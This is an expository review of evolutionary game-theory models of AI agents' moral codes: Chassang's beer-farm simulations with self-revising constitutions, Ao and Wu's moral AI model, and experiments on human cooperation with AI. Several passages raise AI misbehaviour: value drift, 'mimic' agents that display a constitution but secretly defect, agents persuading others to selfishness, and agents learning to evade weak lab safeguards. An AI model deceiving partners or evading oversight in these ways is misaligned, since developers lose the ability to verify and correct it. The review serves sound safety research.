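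*Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) lists three common ways to end this regress in theories of human punishment, and rejects them all. The first assumes that a state does the punishing, which fails to explain societies without a state. The second assumes that punishers lose nothing by punishing, although they nearly always lose something. The third lets the chain go on forever, so that people punish non-punishers, then those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic of the infinite chain but say it "seems like a mathematical trick".

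Their own answer is conformity. People copy successful behaviour, but they also tend to copy common behaviour. Conformity alone can hardly preserve cooperation, because it would need more weight than success does, and then no new practice could ever spread. Punishment is easier to preserve. If nearly everyone cooperates, punishers act only when somebody makes a mistake, so they lose very little compared with people who never punish. The weight on conformity has to exceed roughly

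error rate × cost of punishing / loss to the person punished.

With mistakes in 1 per cent of cases, a cost of 1 and a loss of 4, a weight on conformity of about 0.25 per cent is enough. Each further level of punishment is needed even less often, so conformity of any strength can keep some level stable. That level then stabilises the one below it, and so on down to cooperation.

AI agents could use the same remedy if they gave some weight to what is common when revising their rules. On Chassang's farms, however, agents see only their own recent history and constitution when they revise. Conformity would also protect selfishness just as well once most farms were selfish.

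### A rule that demands itself of partners

Chassang ends the regress with a clause that refers to itself. His "norm enforcer" shares, refuses partners that don't share, and refuses partners whose trading rules, including this one, are weaker than its own. Any farm that weakens its constitution in any respect loses all its trade with the norm enforcers. Unlike the infinite chain of human punishers, this rule can be written in one sentence, and a partner can check it by reading it.

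Such a population is evolutionarily stable. If a share ε of farms are mutants of one kind, a norm enforcer meets another norm enforcer with probability 1 − ε and invests (1 − s)(1 − ε) on average. A mutant can trade only with its own kind, so it invests at most ε. The norm enforcers stay ahead as long as

ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

When half of the beer goes to humans, this invasion barrier is one third. In an economy of a hundred farms, the norm enforcers can therefore drive out 33 selfish farms but not 34. A developer with a hundred selfish farms would have to convert 67 of them at once to establish the code. The code is more robust when it demands less beer for humans. The barrier would rise to 47 per cent if farms sent humans only 10 per cent of their beer, and fall to 9 per cent if they sent 90 per cent.

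The norm enforcer resembles CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. One version of Chassang's rule refuses any partner with different rules, as CliqueBot does. Another refuses only partners that are less demanding in some respect, so a population could accept stricter newcomers. Both depend on all the farms agreeing on what counts as a weaker rule. Agreement is easy when a constitution is a string of zeros and ones, but much harder when it is written in English.

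### When mutants keep arriving

The stability test assumes that a few mutants enter a very large population only once. In a small population where mutants keep arriving, their share will eventually exceed any barrier by chance, so the question becomes which state the population is in most of the time.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob developed a test for this case in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and the economist Peyton Young published a similar one that year. They assume a finite population in which every agent has a small probability of mutating in each round, then calculate the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run as the mutation rate shrinks towards zero. The states whose share does not also shrink to zero are stochastically stable.

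In the earlier example of two protocols, A earns 3 with its own kind, B earns 2, and mixed pairs earn nothing. In a population of a hundred agents that choose best replies, about 60 must mutate at once for the population to leave A, and about 40 for it to leave B. If mutations are rare, 60 at once are far less likely than 40, so the population spends nearly all its time on A.

A population doesn't always settle on the better option. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) gives an example in which one strategy earns 8 against itself and 0 against a second strategy, while the second earns 6 against itself and 4 against the first. Mutants have to make up 40 per cent of the population to end the 8-point state and 60 per cent to end the 6-point state, so agents mostly earn 6.

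On Chassang's farms, a single mutant can be enough. Chance decides which farms die and which win the vacant places, so one selfish farm may occasionally grow into a majority although the odds are against it at first. Its fixation probability is the chance that its descendants take over the whole population if no other mutation occurs. When mutations are very rare, each one either dies out or takes over before the next arrives. If norm enforcers and selfish farms turn into each other equally often, the share of time that everyone is a norm enforcer is

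φ_E / (φ_E + φ_S),

where φ_E is the fixation probability of a lone norm enforcer among selfish farms, and φ_S is that of a lone selfish farm among norm enforcers.

Take ten farms, s = 0.5, and one death at a time. With one selfish farm, the selfish side is 4.5 times as likely to lose a farm as to gain one. With two the ratio is 2, and with three it is 1.17. With four selfish farms the ratio is 0.75, so the odds now favour them. A lone norm enforcer has to reach a group of seven before the odds turn in its favour. Chassang's formulas give

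φ_S = 1/(2 − s)^(N − 1) and φ_E = ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N − 1),

where N is the number of farms. Here φ_S is about 1 in 38 and φ_E is 1 in 19,683. The population is therefore selfish 512 times as long as it is aligned, and norm enforcers hold it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. As N grows, their share of the time approaches zero. Norm enforcement is evolutionarily stable but not stochastically stable.

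The table applies the same formulas to smaller demands, again for ten farms. The last column multiplies the norm enforcers' share of the time by what they send.

| Share sent to humans | Invasion barrier | Time under norm enforcers | Humans' long-run share of beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 28% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 41% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Humans would get much more in the long run by asking for a tenth of the beer than by asking for half, though not a lot in either case.

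The long run can be extremely long, however, because a lone selfish farm among a hundred norm enforcers has a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁷ of taking over. If mutations were rare enough, norm enforcement would last as long as any developer could care about. The practical danger is frequent mutation, because new selfish farms then arrive before the norm enforcers have removed the old ones. With a hundred farms and 40 deaths per round, the model's investment rules imply that a norm-enforcing majority can't last if more than about 5 per cent of farms switch type each round.

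### Sharing only when enough others share

Norm enforcers do worst when they are few. They find hardly any partners and still give away half of what they make. Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic norm enforcer", whose behaviour depends on how common its own type is. Three thresholds govern it, which he sets at 50, 85 and 95 per cent in a numerical check:

- Below the first threshold, it trades with everyone and sends nothing to humans, exactly like a selfish farm.
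- Between the first and the second, it trades only with its own type but still sends nothing.
- Above the second, it begins to share, and above the third it shares in full.

When pragmatic farms are a minority, they invest as much as selfish ones, so only chance changes their numbers. Once they are a majority, they gain from trading only with each other, because they are more likely than selfish farms to find a partner. They begin to share only at the second threshold, which must be high enough that sharing farms invest no less than selfish ones. With s = 0.5, that means at least two-thirds of farms must be pragmatic. At 85 per cent, a pragmatic farm that shared half would invest 0.425, compared with 0.15 for a selfish farm.

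Under these conditions, Chassang proves that all the farms are pragmatic at least half of the time, however many farms there are. With ten farms and the thresholds above, this rises to at least 98 per cent of the time, because a lone pragmatic farm has about a 14 per cent chance of taking over a selfish population, while a lone selfish farm has at most a 0.23 per cent chance of taking over a pragmatic one.

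Chassang also checked a version with 30 farms and a third type, which shares but enforces nothing. In this version, a constitution can decay in two steps, first losing its enforcement and then its sharing. Pragmatic enforcement still did far better than the other codes when mutations were rare.

### Language models on the farms

In Chassang's simulation, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision on 100 farms over 100 rounds. In each round, 40 farms died. He ran the simulation ten times for each of four constitutions, giving all farms the same one at the start of each run.

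All four constitutions required farms to avoid rotten seeds. All except the pragmatic one also required farms to return at least 50 per cent of their beer to humans, whoever their partner was. The altruist constitution had no other rules. The altruistic enforcer constitution also required farms to refuse partners that didn't commit to returning at least 40 per cent. The norm enforcer constitution added a rule against partners that weren't selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".

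The pragmatic constitution had two conditional rules. Under the first, a farm was to return 50 per cent if its partner committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. The second depended on the share of beer that had gone to humans in the previous round, which the farm was told. If that share was above 40 per cent, the farm applied all its trading restrictions. If it was below 40 per cent, the farm required only that its partner return something.

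Farms also had to learn which seeds grew well. Seeds came in five colours that yielded between 1 and 5 units, and the order of the colours by yield differed between farms. A farm's only memory was its constitution, which could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each, so moral rules and farming notes shared that limited space.

After each round, in a quarter of the farms chosen at random, the model rewrote one of the constitution's ten slots from scratch, using only what had just happened on that farm. It then revised every farm's whole constitution, with instructions to keep existing principles unless it could merge them without losing information, and to add new observations.

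The table shows averages per run. The alignment share is the percentage of all beer produced that went to humans.

| Constitution | Alignment share | Beer to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

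Each additional kind of enforcement raised the share of beer that humans received. But norm enforcers refused so many trades that humans got only 60 units more from them than from the simpler enforcers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pragmatic farms produced about as much beer as the norm enforcers and sent humans roughly a quarter more. That was still only about half of what humans would have received if every trade had succeeded and every farm had kept to 50 per cent.

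Alignment declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6 per cent under the first three. The pragmatic farms did better than the other two kinds of enforcer throughout, but their alignment also kept falling.

Many late constitutions still mentioned humans or had a partial sharing rule, but the commitment had become weaker or conditional, or had given way to growth and seed information. The decline therefore didn't look like a takeover by openly selfish farms. Refusing trades was meant to protect sharing, and the theory predicts that such enforcement disappears before sharing does. Here, farms still refused many trades after they had mostly stopped sharing.

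Mutation alone may explain much of this decline. Each round, a random rewrite hits any given slot on 2.5 per cent of farms. If a rewrite always erased the sharing rule, half of all lines of descent would lose it within about 27 rounds and 92 per cent within 100, even if sharing put no farm at a disadvantage. Some rewrites may have restored a sharing rule, since farms could see what they had sent to humans. A run in which vacant places went to random farms would show how much of the decline was due to selection. Chassang chose the high rates of death and mutation to make the simulation cheaper to run, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence of how fast real agents would drift.

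The written rules also had gaps. A farm could lower its promise from 50 to 40 per cent and invest a fifth more while still satisfying every enforcer. The pragmatic constitution had a larger gap. When the average fell below 40 per cent, pragmatic farms accepted any partner that returned something, and still returned half themselves if the partner had committed to sharing. A partner that promised 10 per cent could then invest 0.9 of its beer, compared with 0.5 for the pragmatic farm. This violates the proof's requirement that pragmatic farms never invest less than selfish ones. Chassang kept some sharing in the code on purpose, because real drift doesn't go straight to zero.

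### What the defence depends on

Chassang concedes that his most important assumption is that agents can see each other's constitutions. Suppose a mimic farm displays the norm enforcers' constitution but secretly keeps all its beer, and each partner has a probability p of noticing before it trades. The mimic invests 1 − p on average, while an honest farm invests 1 − s, where s is the share of beer the code requires. The norm enforcers keep the mimic out only if p is greater than s, so if the code requires half of the beer, partners must detect more than half of the mimics. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for Claude, but outsiders may struggle to check whether the model applies it to every decision. He suggests that agents could instead judge each other by past choices.

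Trade must also be necessary. If a selfish farm can grow both crops and make a share v of the usual beer alone, it does better than the norm enforcers once v exceeds 1 − s. If half goes to humans, a selfish farm can invade by making just over half the usual beer alone. Chassang accepts that enforcement can't work once production is heavily concentrated. He doesn't think having only a few model providers would necessarily be a problem, because agents built on the same model can have different constitutions. But if one provider's model runs more than a third of the farms, a single bad update could push the norm enforcers past their barrier.

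The long-run results assume that each type mutates into the other equally often. Chassang considers this optimistic, since there are many ways to weaken a principle and few ways to rediscover it. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that if mutation rates can differ freely between states, suitable rates can make almost any state that is stable without mutation the long-run outcome. In their example, the 8-point state replaces the 6-point state as the long-run outcome if agents experiment much less when they are doing well. If the mutation rate is 1 per cent in the 6-point state, it would have to be below about 0.1 per cent in the 8-point state.

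Where a single mutant can take over, it also matters how often farms switch in each direction. If pragmatic farms turn selfish ten times as often as selfish farms turn pragmatic, the guaranteed share of time for ten pragmatic farms falls from 98 to 86 per cent. If they do so a hundred times as often, it falls to 39 per cent. For norm enforcers to hold the population half of the time, selfish farms would have to turn into norm enforcers 512 times as often as norm enforcers turn selfish.

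These rates are partly a design choice. Chassang's agents may rewrite any part of their constitution, but a developer could lock the moral rules and let agents edit only their farming notes, or restore the original rules at regular intervals. Either would probably protect the sharing rule better than cleverer enforcement, as long as the developer still controls the agents. Chassang assumes the developer lacks that control to see whether agents can police themselves.

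The constitutions ranked similarly across models. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, ten runs per constitution gave alignment shares of 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 per cent, in the same order as before. The pragmatic constitution also came first in single runs with gpt-5-mini, at 42.1 per cent. When random rewrites in the gpt-5-mini runs hit only slots in use, norm enforcers fell slightly behind the simpler enforcers, at 26.0 against 28.5 per cent. The smaller models had trouble interpreting their partners' rules, so Chassang gave them summaries. Within each run, however, every farm used the same model. Farms with different models might disagree about whether a partner's rule is "like this one" and refuse each other even if none of them is selfish.

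### Whether a suspended rule is still the designed value

A developer who wants agents to share with humans may hesitate to release agents that share only when most others do. With Chassang's thresholds, humans receive nothing from an economy in which 80 per cent of farms are pragmatic, so anyone looking at its output would conclude that the code had failed.

Chassang argues that a principle can still have meaning when its application depends on survival, and that agents which keep to it unconditionally may disappear. This is convincing if the developer cares about how much humans receive over time. Ten norm enforcers would send half of their beer in every round they controlled, but in the long run they would control only one round in 500, while the pragmatic farms would control nearly all the rounds.

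It is less convincing for other kinds of values. Humans who receive no beer this year may receive some later, but if the rule forbids killing or deceiving people, suspending it while the agents are in a minority permits the conduct the developer wanted to prevent. For such rules, a developer may reasonably prefer agents that keep the rule and die out to agents that survive by breaking it.

Conditional sharing is also harder to verify. A pragmatic farm in a minority acts like a selfish one, so a selfish farm can claim to be pragmatic and waiting for more farms to share. Agents also have a reason to underestimate how many others share, because a low estimate lets them keep more for themselves. Chassang's written version limits this problem by making sharing depend on the partner's commitment and basing the trading rules on a published average. Two pragmatic farms that trade with each other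 should therefore return half even after a bad round.

### Ideas that pass between agents

In the model, a value spreads only when the farm that holds it wins new farms, not when one agent persuades another. Chassang compares such persuasion, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, to the way bacteria spread antibiotic resistance by passing small rings of DNA to unrelated neighbours.

Persuasion can weaken the protection that norm enforcers get from refusing trade. A rare selfish farm among them wins almost no new farms, so at Chassang's death rate the selfish type loses about 40 per cent of its members each round. But selfishness still spreads if every hundred selfish farms persuade more than about 40 others per round. Norm enforcers can also persuade selfish farms, so the effect depends on which type persuades more farms to switch.

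Chassang draws practical lessons from the comparison with bacteria. A developer that finds a misaligned agent should also trace the files and messages the agent has created or used and keep other agents from reading them. Laboratories that experiment with agents behind weak safeguards put everyone else at risk, because the agents can learn to get around the safeguards and pass on what they learn. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can plan ahead, so he also compares them to insurgents who hide in a larger population. He concludes from this that developers should train agents to recognise bad conduct in others, preserve the evidence and report it to humans, since no central monitor can watch every interaction.

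## A moral AI that users may choose or refuse

Chassang's farms copy their constitutions into new farms, but most AI products can't copy themselves and last only as long as people use them. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu model a moral code that depends on user demand. Selection acts on the users, whose preferences determine which AI they want. The main result is that a moral AI can reduce the number of people who want it by getting people to cooperate.

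### Two kinds of people and two kinds of AI

In the model, people meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A share x of them are conditional cooperators, who feel an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation. If b = 3, they value mutual cooperation at 6, more than the 5 points they could get by exploiting a cooperative partner. The others are selfish and care only about points. Everyone knows x, but nobody can see another person's preferences.

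Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects the partner to cooperate with probability q values cooperating at 6q and defecting at 5q + (1 − q). Cooperating is at least as good if q is 1/2 or more. For other payoffs, the threshold is

(P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S).

Selfish people always defect, so conditional cooperators have reason to cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40 per cent, everyone defects and earns 1 point, so selection doesn't change the conditional cooperators' share.

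Suppose each person acts through an AI agent and can choose between two kinds. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI does whatever its user wants. Both are free to use, and people see each other's choice of AI before they act. Choosing the moral AI is therefore a visible commitment to cooperate, similar to the readable programs described earlier. Unlike CliqueBot, which defects against any program that differs from it, the moral AI cooperates with everyone, including defectors.

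Ao and Wu prove that selfish people never choose the moral AI in this version of the model. A conditional cooperator may choose it because other conditional cooperators will see the restriction and cooperate in return. For the first person to adopt it, each such partner turns mutual defection, worth 1, into mutual cooperation, worth 6. Each selfish partner turns 1 point into 0. Adopting is worthwhile if 5x exceeds 1 − x, so conditional cooperators must make up more than 1/6 of the population. The general cutoff is

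(P − S)/(R + b − S).

The moral AI therefore makes cooperation possible when conditional cooperators make up between a sixth and a half of the population, where they would all defect without it.

### How the moral AI loses its users

Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population. As more of them adopt the moral AI, fewer remain among the users of the unconstrained AI, so the restriction induces fewer partners to cooperate. Adoption stops when 70 per cent of conditional cooperators, or 28 per cent of the population, use the moral AI. At that point, only one in six users of the unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator, and conditional cooperators value the two AIs equally.

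At this point, conditional cooperators with the moral AI earn 1.20 points on average, those with the unconstrained AI earn 1.56, and selfish people earn 2.12. All three groups earn more than the 1 point they would get without the moral AI, but selfish people gain the most because they earn 5 points from each user of the moral AI.

Selection now favours selfishness. Ao and Wu assume only that the type that earns more grows. The table uses the discrete replicator rule from the beginning of the report and assumes that points alone determine how fast each type spreads.

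| | Conditional cooperators | Users of the moral AI | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 28.0% | 1.80 |
| After 1 round | 29.1% | 15.0% | 1.45 |
| After 2 rounds | 21.8% | 6.1% | 1.19 |
| After 3 rounds | 18.1% | 1.7% | 1.05 |
| After 4 rounds | 17.0% | 0.4% | 1.01 |
| Limit | 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 |

A user of the moral AI earns 3x points, where x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Once x falls below one third, these users earn less than the 1 point they would get if everyone defected. They still choose the moral AI because they value mutual cooperation at 6, but selection depends only on the 3 points they earn from it.

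Everyone eventually defects again, as they would have without the moral AI, but conditional cooperators now make up a sixth of the population instead of 40 per cent. The total payoff to each place in the population over the whole period is, however, about 1.5 points higher. If conditional cooperators start above one half, their share can fall even without the moral AI, because they may cooperate and be exploited, but that decline would stop at about one half.

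When conditional cooperators make up less than a sixth of the population, selection doesn't act on their share, so it can change by random drift. If it drifts above a sixth, some of them adopt the moral AI again, and selection pushes their share back down. The moral AI could therefore reappear from time to time without becoming established.

Hendrycks also expects constrained AI to lose out, but he thinks this is because the constraint handicaps it. In Ao and Wu's model, the constraint attracts users, and the AI loses them because it changes the population they come from.

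### Hidden choices and leaky constraints

In practice, people may not know which AI their partner uses, so Ao and Wu let each person see the partner's choice only with probability ρ. With the payoffs used here, their result holds if ρ is above 1/3, and the adoption cutoff becomes 1/(6ρ). If people see the choice half of the time, the cutoff rises from 1/6 to 1/3. In a population with 40 per cent conditional cooperators, only a third of them would then adopt the moral AI, instead of 70 per cent. Cooperation would be lower at the start, but the conditional cooperators' share of the population would stop falling at 33 per cent rather than 17.

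Making the moral AI easier to recognise therefore increases cooperation in the short run but leaves fewer cooperative people in the long run. Selfish people benefit because more conditional cooperators give up the option of defecting. In Ely and Szentes's result, by contrast, better visibility protects the designed value because it helps buyers avoid faulty machines.

Suppose instead that a user of the moral AI can bypass its constraint with probability ε, and that partners know ε but can't see whether a bypass has occurred. As long as ε is small (below 1/3 with these payoffs), conditional cooperators still cooperate with anyone who uses the moral AI, and its users can occasionally defect when they would otherwise be exploited. This makes the moral AI slightly more attractive, so people use it even when conditional cooperators make up a smaller share of the population. The cutoff falls to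 15.5 per cent when the bypass rate is 10 per cent, and to 14.3 per cent when it is 20 per cent. Users may thus prefer a slightly unreliable moral code to a perfectly binding one, although the unreliable code lets selection against conditional cooperators continue further.

### The right to refuse a partner

In the basic model, two people who meet have to deal with each other. In another extension, either can walk away after seeing the other's AI, in which case both get o points. The value of o lies between S and R, and here it is 0.5.

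In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI, refuses to deal with users of the unconstrained one, and earns 3 points. A selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would find no partner and get 0.5. Conditional cooperators and selfish people earn the same, so selection no longer favours either type. Use of the moral AI also stops depending on cooperative preferences, because selfish people need it to find partners.

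When one of Chassang's farms refuses a selfish partner, it loses a trade and protects only others. Here, refusing also protects the person who refuses, because someone whose AI can only cooperate gets 0 from a defector and 0.5 by walking away.

Drift can still weaken this protection, as it does any sanction that goes unused. Once more than 56 per cent of users would accept any partner, a selfish person earns more by switching to the unconstrained AI. But as selfish people switch, users who refuse them as partners earn more than users who accept them, so selection favours refusal again.

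Ao and Wu show that other equilibria still favour selfish people, including one in which nobody uses the right to refuse. As before, one in six users of the unconstrained AI is a conditional cooperator. Accepting a partner who uses that AI is therefore worth 6 × 1/6 = 1 to a conditional cooperator with the moral AI, while walking away is worth 0.5. The conditional cooperator accepts, and selfish people continue to exploit users of the moral AI.

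In another equilibrium, all conditional cooperators choose the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone else, while selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and deal with each other. If walking away earns o = 0.5 points, this can happen when conditional cooperators make up between 8.3 and 16.7 per cent of the population. At 10 per cent, they earn 0.75 points on average, while selfish people earn 0.95, because conditional cooperators seldom meet each other and mostly walk away. Refusal can therefore reduce the share of conditional cooperators below the point at which selection would stop in the basic model.

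In any equilibrium, selfish people earn at least as much as conditional cooperators, because they can choose the same AI, accept the same partners and defect whenever they are free to. Refusal can therefore at best make the two types' earnings equal.

Which equilibrium people reach depends partly on how many use the moral AI at the start. Suppose a share z of the population uses it and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person then earns 0.5 + 2.5z with the moral AI and 1 − 0.5z with the unconstrained one, so the moral AI is better once z exceeds 1/6. If walking away is worth almost nothing, the threshold rises to 1/4. If it is worth at least 1 point, any positive share is enough. A developer could therefore make refusal the default setting and introduce the moral AI to a whole trading platform at once, rather than to scattered customers.

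Refusal also depends on accurate labels, since a mimic can put the moral label on an unconstrained AI. When o = 0.5, users of the moral AI can keep mimics out only if they detect more than 44 per cent of them.

### AI agents as players of their own

Ao and Wu's AI agents act for people. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) presents a related model in which AI agents are instead additional players in a population of human-like agents. "Samaritan" AIs always cooperate, while "discriminatory" AIs cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The AIs never change, but the human-like agents copy each other and may also copy the AIs.

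The preprint, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, gives the copying rule. An agent with payoff f copies another with payoff g with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))).

The number β is the intensity of selection. If β is 0, payoffs don't matter and the agent copies half the time. If β is large, it almost always copies agents that earn more and almost never those that earn less.

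Samaritans spread cooperation by example, but defectors earn 5 points from them. Discriminatory AIs do whatever their partner does, so they don't set an example. They encourage cooperation through payoffs, since a cooperator earns 3 points from them and a defector earns 1. Zimmaro and colleagues found that Samaritans led to more cooperation than Discriminatory AIs when β was small, and less when it was large.

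In the preprint's general equations for very large populations, this depends strongly on β. With the payoffs used here, all human-like agents end up cooperating if Samaritans make up more than 1 − e^(−2β) of the whole population. This threshold is 18 per cent at β = 0.1 and 86 per cent at β = 1. The preprint also gives a simplified formula with a different threshold, but that formula doesn't follow from the general one. Discriminatory AIs have to make up more than a third of the population for cooperation to start spreading and more than half for everyone to cooperate, whatever the value of β.

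This seems to contradict Ao and Wu, in whose model agents that always cooperate help selfish people spread. But the number of Samaritans is fixed, so low earnings can't reduce it. If their owners could withdraw them, Samaritans surrounded by defectors would soon disappear. Their effect also depends on people copying them despite their low earnings. The published paper reports that cooperation increases if human-like agents can tell AIs from humans and ignore how well the AIs are doing. A public body that pays for Samaritans could therefore promote cooperation in a society where people give little weight to payoffs, but a product that has to attract users does not have that support.

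Discriminatory AIs avoid exploitation, but the model assumes that they recognise their partners' intentions perfectly. In Ao and Wu's model, people only have to judge which AI a partner uses, which is probably easier to verify than the partner's intentions.

### Whether people exploit an AI that always cooperates

Ao and Wu's argument depends on selfish people exploiting the moral AI. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before each round, and people knew whether they were playing with a machine. They cooperated significantly less with AI agents that almost always cooperated than with other humans. When asked what other participants would do, some people paired with these agents expected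 most participants to return the cooperation, and others expected most to exploit it.

Only "fair" agents, which gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the common one, drew as much cooperation as humans did. These agents sometimes broke their promises, which suggests that occasional defection needn't drive partners away. But fair and cooperative agents may also have differed in how they talked.

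In that experiment, exploiting the AI didn't harm another participant. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a study closer to Ao and Wu's setting, in which ChatGPT decided for real people who received the resulting payoffs. The study had 3,552 participants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated 49 per cent of the time if they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner and 56 per cent if a human was deciding.

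The experiment suggests that people may be less willing to cooperate when they can see that their partner uses an AI. But ChatGPT was free to defect, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat an AI that can only cooperate. If conditional cooperators cooperated with users of the moral AI one-eighth less often than the model assumes, the adoption cutoff would rise from 16.7 to 19 per cent. People also seemed to anticipate their partners' reaction, since they delegated 41 per cent of decisions when their partner couldn't tell and 38 per cent when the partner could. Users may therefore want to hide their choice to use the moral AI, but the model requires that partners can see it.

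Exploitation also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States. The American participants cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while those in Japan cooperated equally with both.

People who adopt a moral AI may earn less than non-adopters even if nobody exploits them. In a negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who let an AI negotiate for them gained 0.201 on average, while their unassisted partners gained 0.218. The AI found better deals for everyone, but the partners benefited at least as much. If gains determine which practices spread, such an AI could lose users even though it makes the whole group better off.

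### Repeated dealings, prices and penalties

Ao and Wu's players meet only once. In a lasting relationship, an AI that can only cooperate is also weak because it can't retaliate. An AI that may defect only after its partner has defected would protect its user better, and partners could still see the restriction.

Repetition also lets users learn whether an AI is what its developer claims. Ao and Wu assume that it is. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers, who can save money by building an unsafe system. Users choose among five strategies, which differ in when users adopt the AI and how often they check its outputs. Checking matters for the moral AI too, because a restriction is a useful commitment only if the AI actually has it.

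The model also gives the two AIs the same price. If the moral AI cost 0.5 points more, the adoption cutoff would rise from 16.7 to 25 per cent. A subsidy of 0.5 points would lower it to 8.3 per cent. A small subsidy is therefore a poor way to protect cooperative preferences, because it would keep the moral AI in use for longer but let the share of conditional cooperators fall to that lower level.

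Laws could protect users more directly. Suppose the expected penalty for defecting against a cooperator is 2.5 points, for example a fine of 25 points with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. A selfish person then earns 2.5 points by exploiting a user of the moral AI and 3 by cooperating. Users of the moral AI therefore earn 3 points with everyone, so selfish people want it too, and selection stops favouring selfish people. Any expected penalty above T − R, which is 2 points here, has this effect.

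*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models the regulators who must impose the penalty as a third population, alongside users and AI creators, and they need incentives to do their job. If users trust AI only when regulators are effective, effective regulation, safe AI and user trust can all develop, as long as regulation is not too expensive.

### How fast each process would run

Ao and Wu assume that people choose their AI quickly and that preferences change slowly. The decline in the table takes about four rounds, but the length of a round depends on how preferences spread. If children inherit them and a generation lasts 25 years, moral AI use falls from 28 per cent to below 1 per cent in about a century. If people instead copy the preferences of more successful acquaintances once a year, the same fall takes about four years.

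Both estimates assume that only the game affects which preferences spread. If everyone also earns 10 points per round from other activities, the same decline takes about 43 rounds, which is 43 years with yearly copying and more than a thousand years with inheritance. A developer would have plenty of time to add a right of refusal.

The Samaritans' example could work faster. Suppose they make up 20 per cent of the population, β is 0.1, and each human-like agent gets an average of one chance per round to copy someone. Starting from universal defection, half of the human-like agents cooperate after about nine rounds and 90 per cent after nearly 60. If a round is a week, reaching 90 per cent takes just over a year.

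AI can also change people's attitudes directly, without any difference in earnings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI. After one eight-round conversation, people who had talked to a flattering AI were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than people who had talked to a non-flattering one. The flattered group also rated the AI's answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

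Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade. But user choice could work against a moral AI well before differences in earnings do, because people may prefer an AI that tells them they are right. An AI that often encourages its users to consider the other side might instead create the conditional cooperators it needs. Ao and Wu's model excludes both effects, because each person's preferences stay fixed and only the shares of the two types change.

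*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how short experiments relate to long-run evolution in mixed human-AI populations. The paper also describes a second way people select AI, by giving feedback that developers use in training. If users reward an AI for exploiting others on their behalf, training may remove its moral code by the next version, long before human preferences have had time to evolve.

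## Language-model populations given moral characters

A population can lose a moral code because agents that follow it leave fewer copies than the others, or because agents stop following it. The ESS test deals mainly with the first cause. Since 2024, several teams have given moral characters to language models and other learning programs and let them compete or learn. Their experiments differ in which of these causes they allow.

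George Price, who wrote the original ESS paper with Maynard Smith, also devised an equation that separates the two. Let z be how often an agent keeps a rule, w the number of copies it leaves, and Δz the difference in rule-keeping between an agent and its copies. (An agent that stays in use counts as its own copy.) From one round to the next, the average of z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

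The bars and the E stand for averages. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if agents that keep the rule more often also leave more copies. The first term therefore measures the change in the mix of agents, and the second measures the change within agents and their lines of descent.

Suppose half of the agents keep a rule 90 per cent of the time and leave an average of 1.1 copies each, while the other half keep it 50 per cent of the time and leave 0.9. Selection, the first term, raises average compliance from 70 to 72 per cent. If every agent also becomes 5 percentage points laxer when it revises its instructions, average compliance falls to 67 per cent, even though selection favours the rule.

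### A simulated hunter-gatherer society

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, allow only the mix to change. They wanted to know how human morality could have evolved, so they put language-model agents into a simulated prehistoric society. Each agent's prompt gives it one of four characters:

- Selfish agents want to live long and have many children, but they don't help anyone, including their children. They may lie, steal and fight.
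- Kin-focused agents care for their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- Reciprocal agents help those who would help them back.
- Universal agents help everyone and never rob or fight, even if someone has hurt them.

A run starts with two agents of each type and lasts up to 80 steps. Agents begin with 20 health points, can have at most 40, and die when their health reaches zero or their age reaches 20. They lose health over time and regain it by gathering plants, which give up to 9 points at once, or by hunting. If an attack on an animal fails, the hunter loses health. The agent that strikes the fatal blow gets all the meat, though it may share. Agents can also send messages, give health to others, fight and rob.

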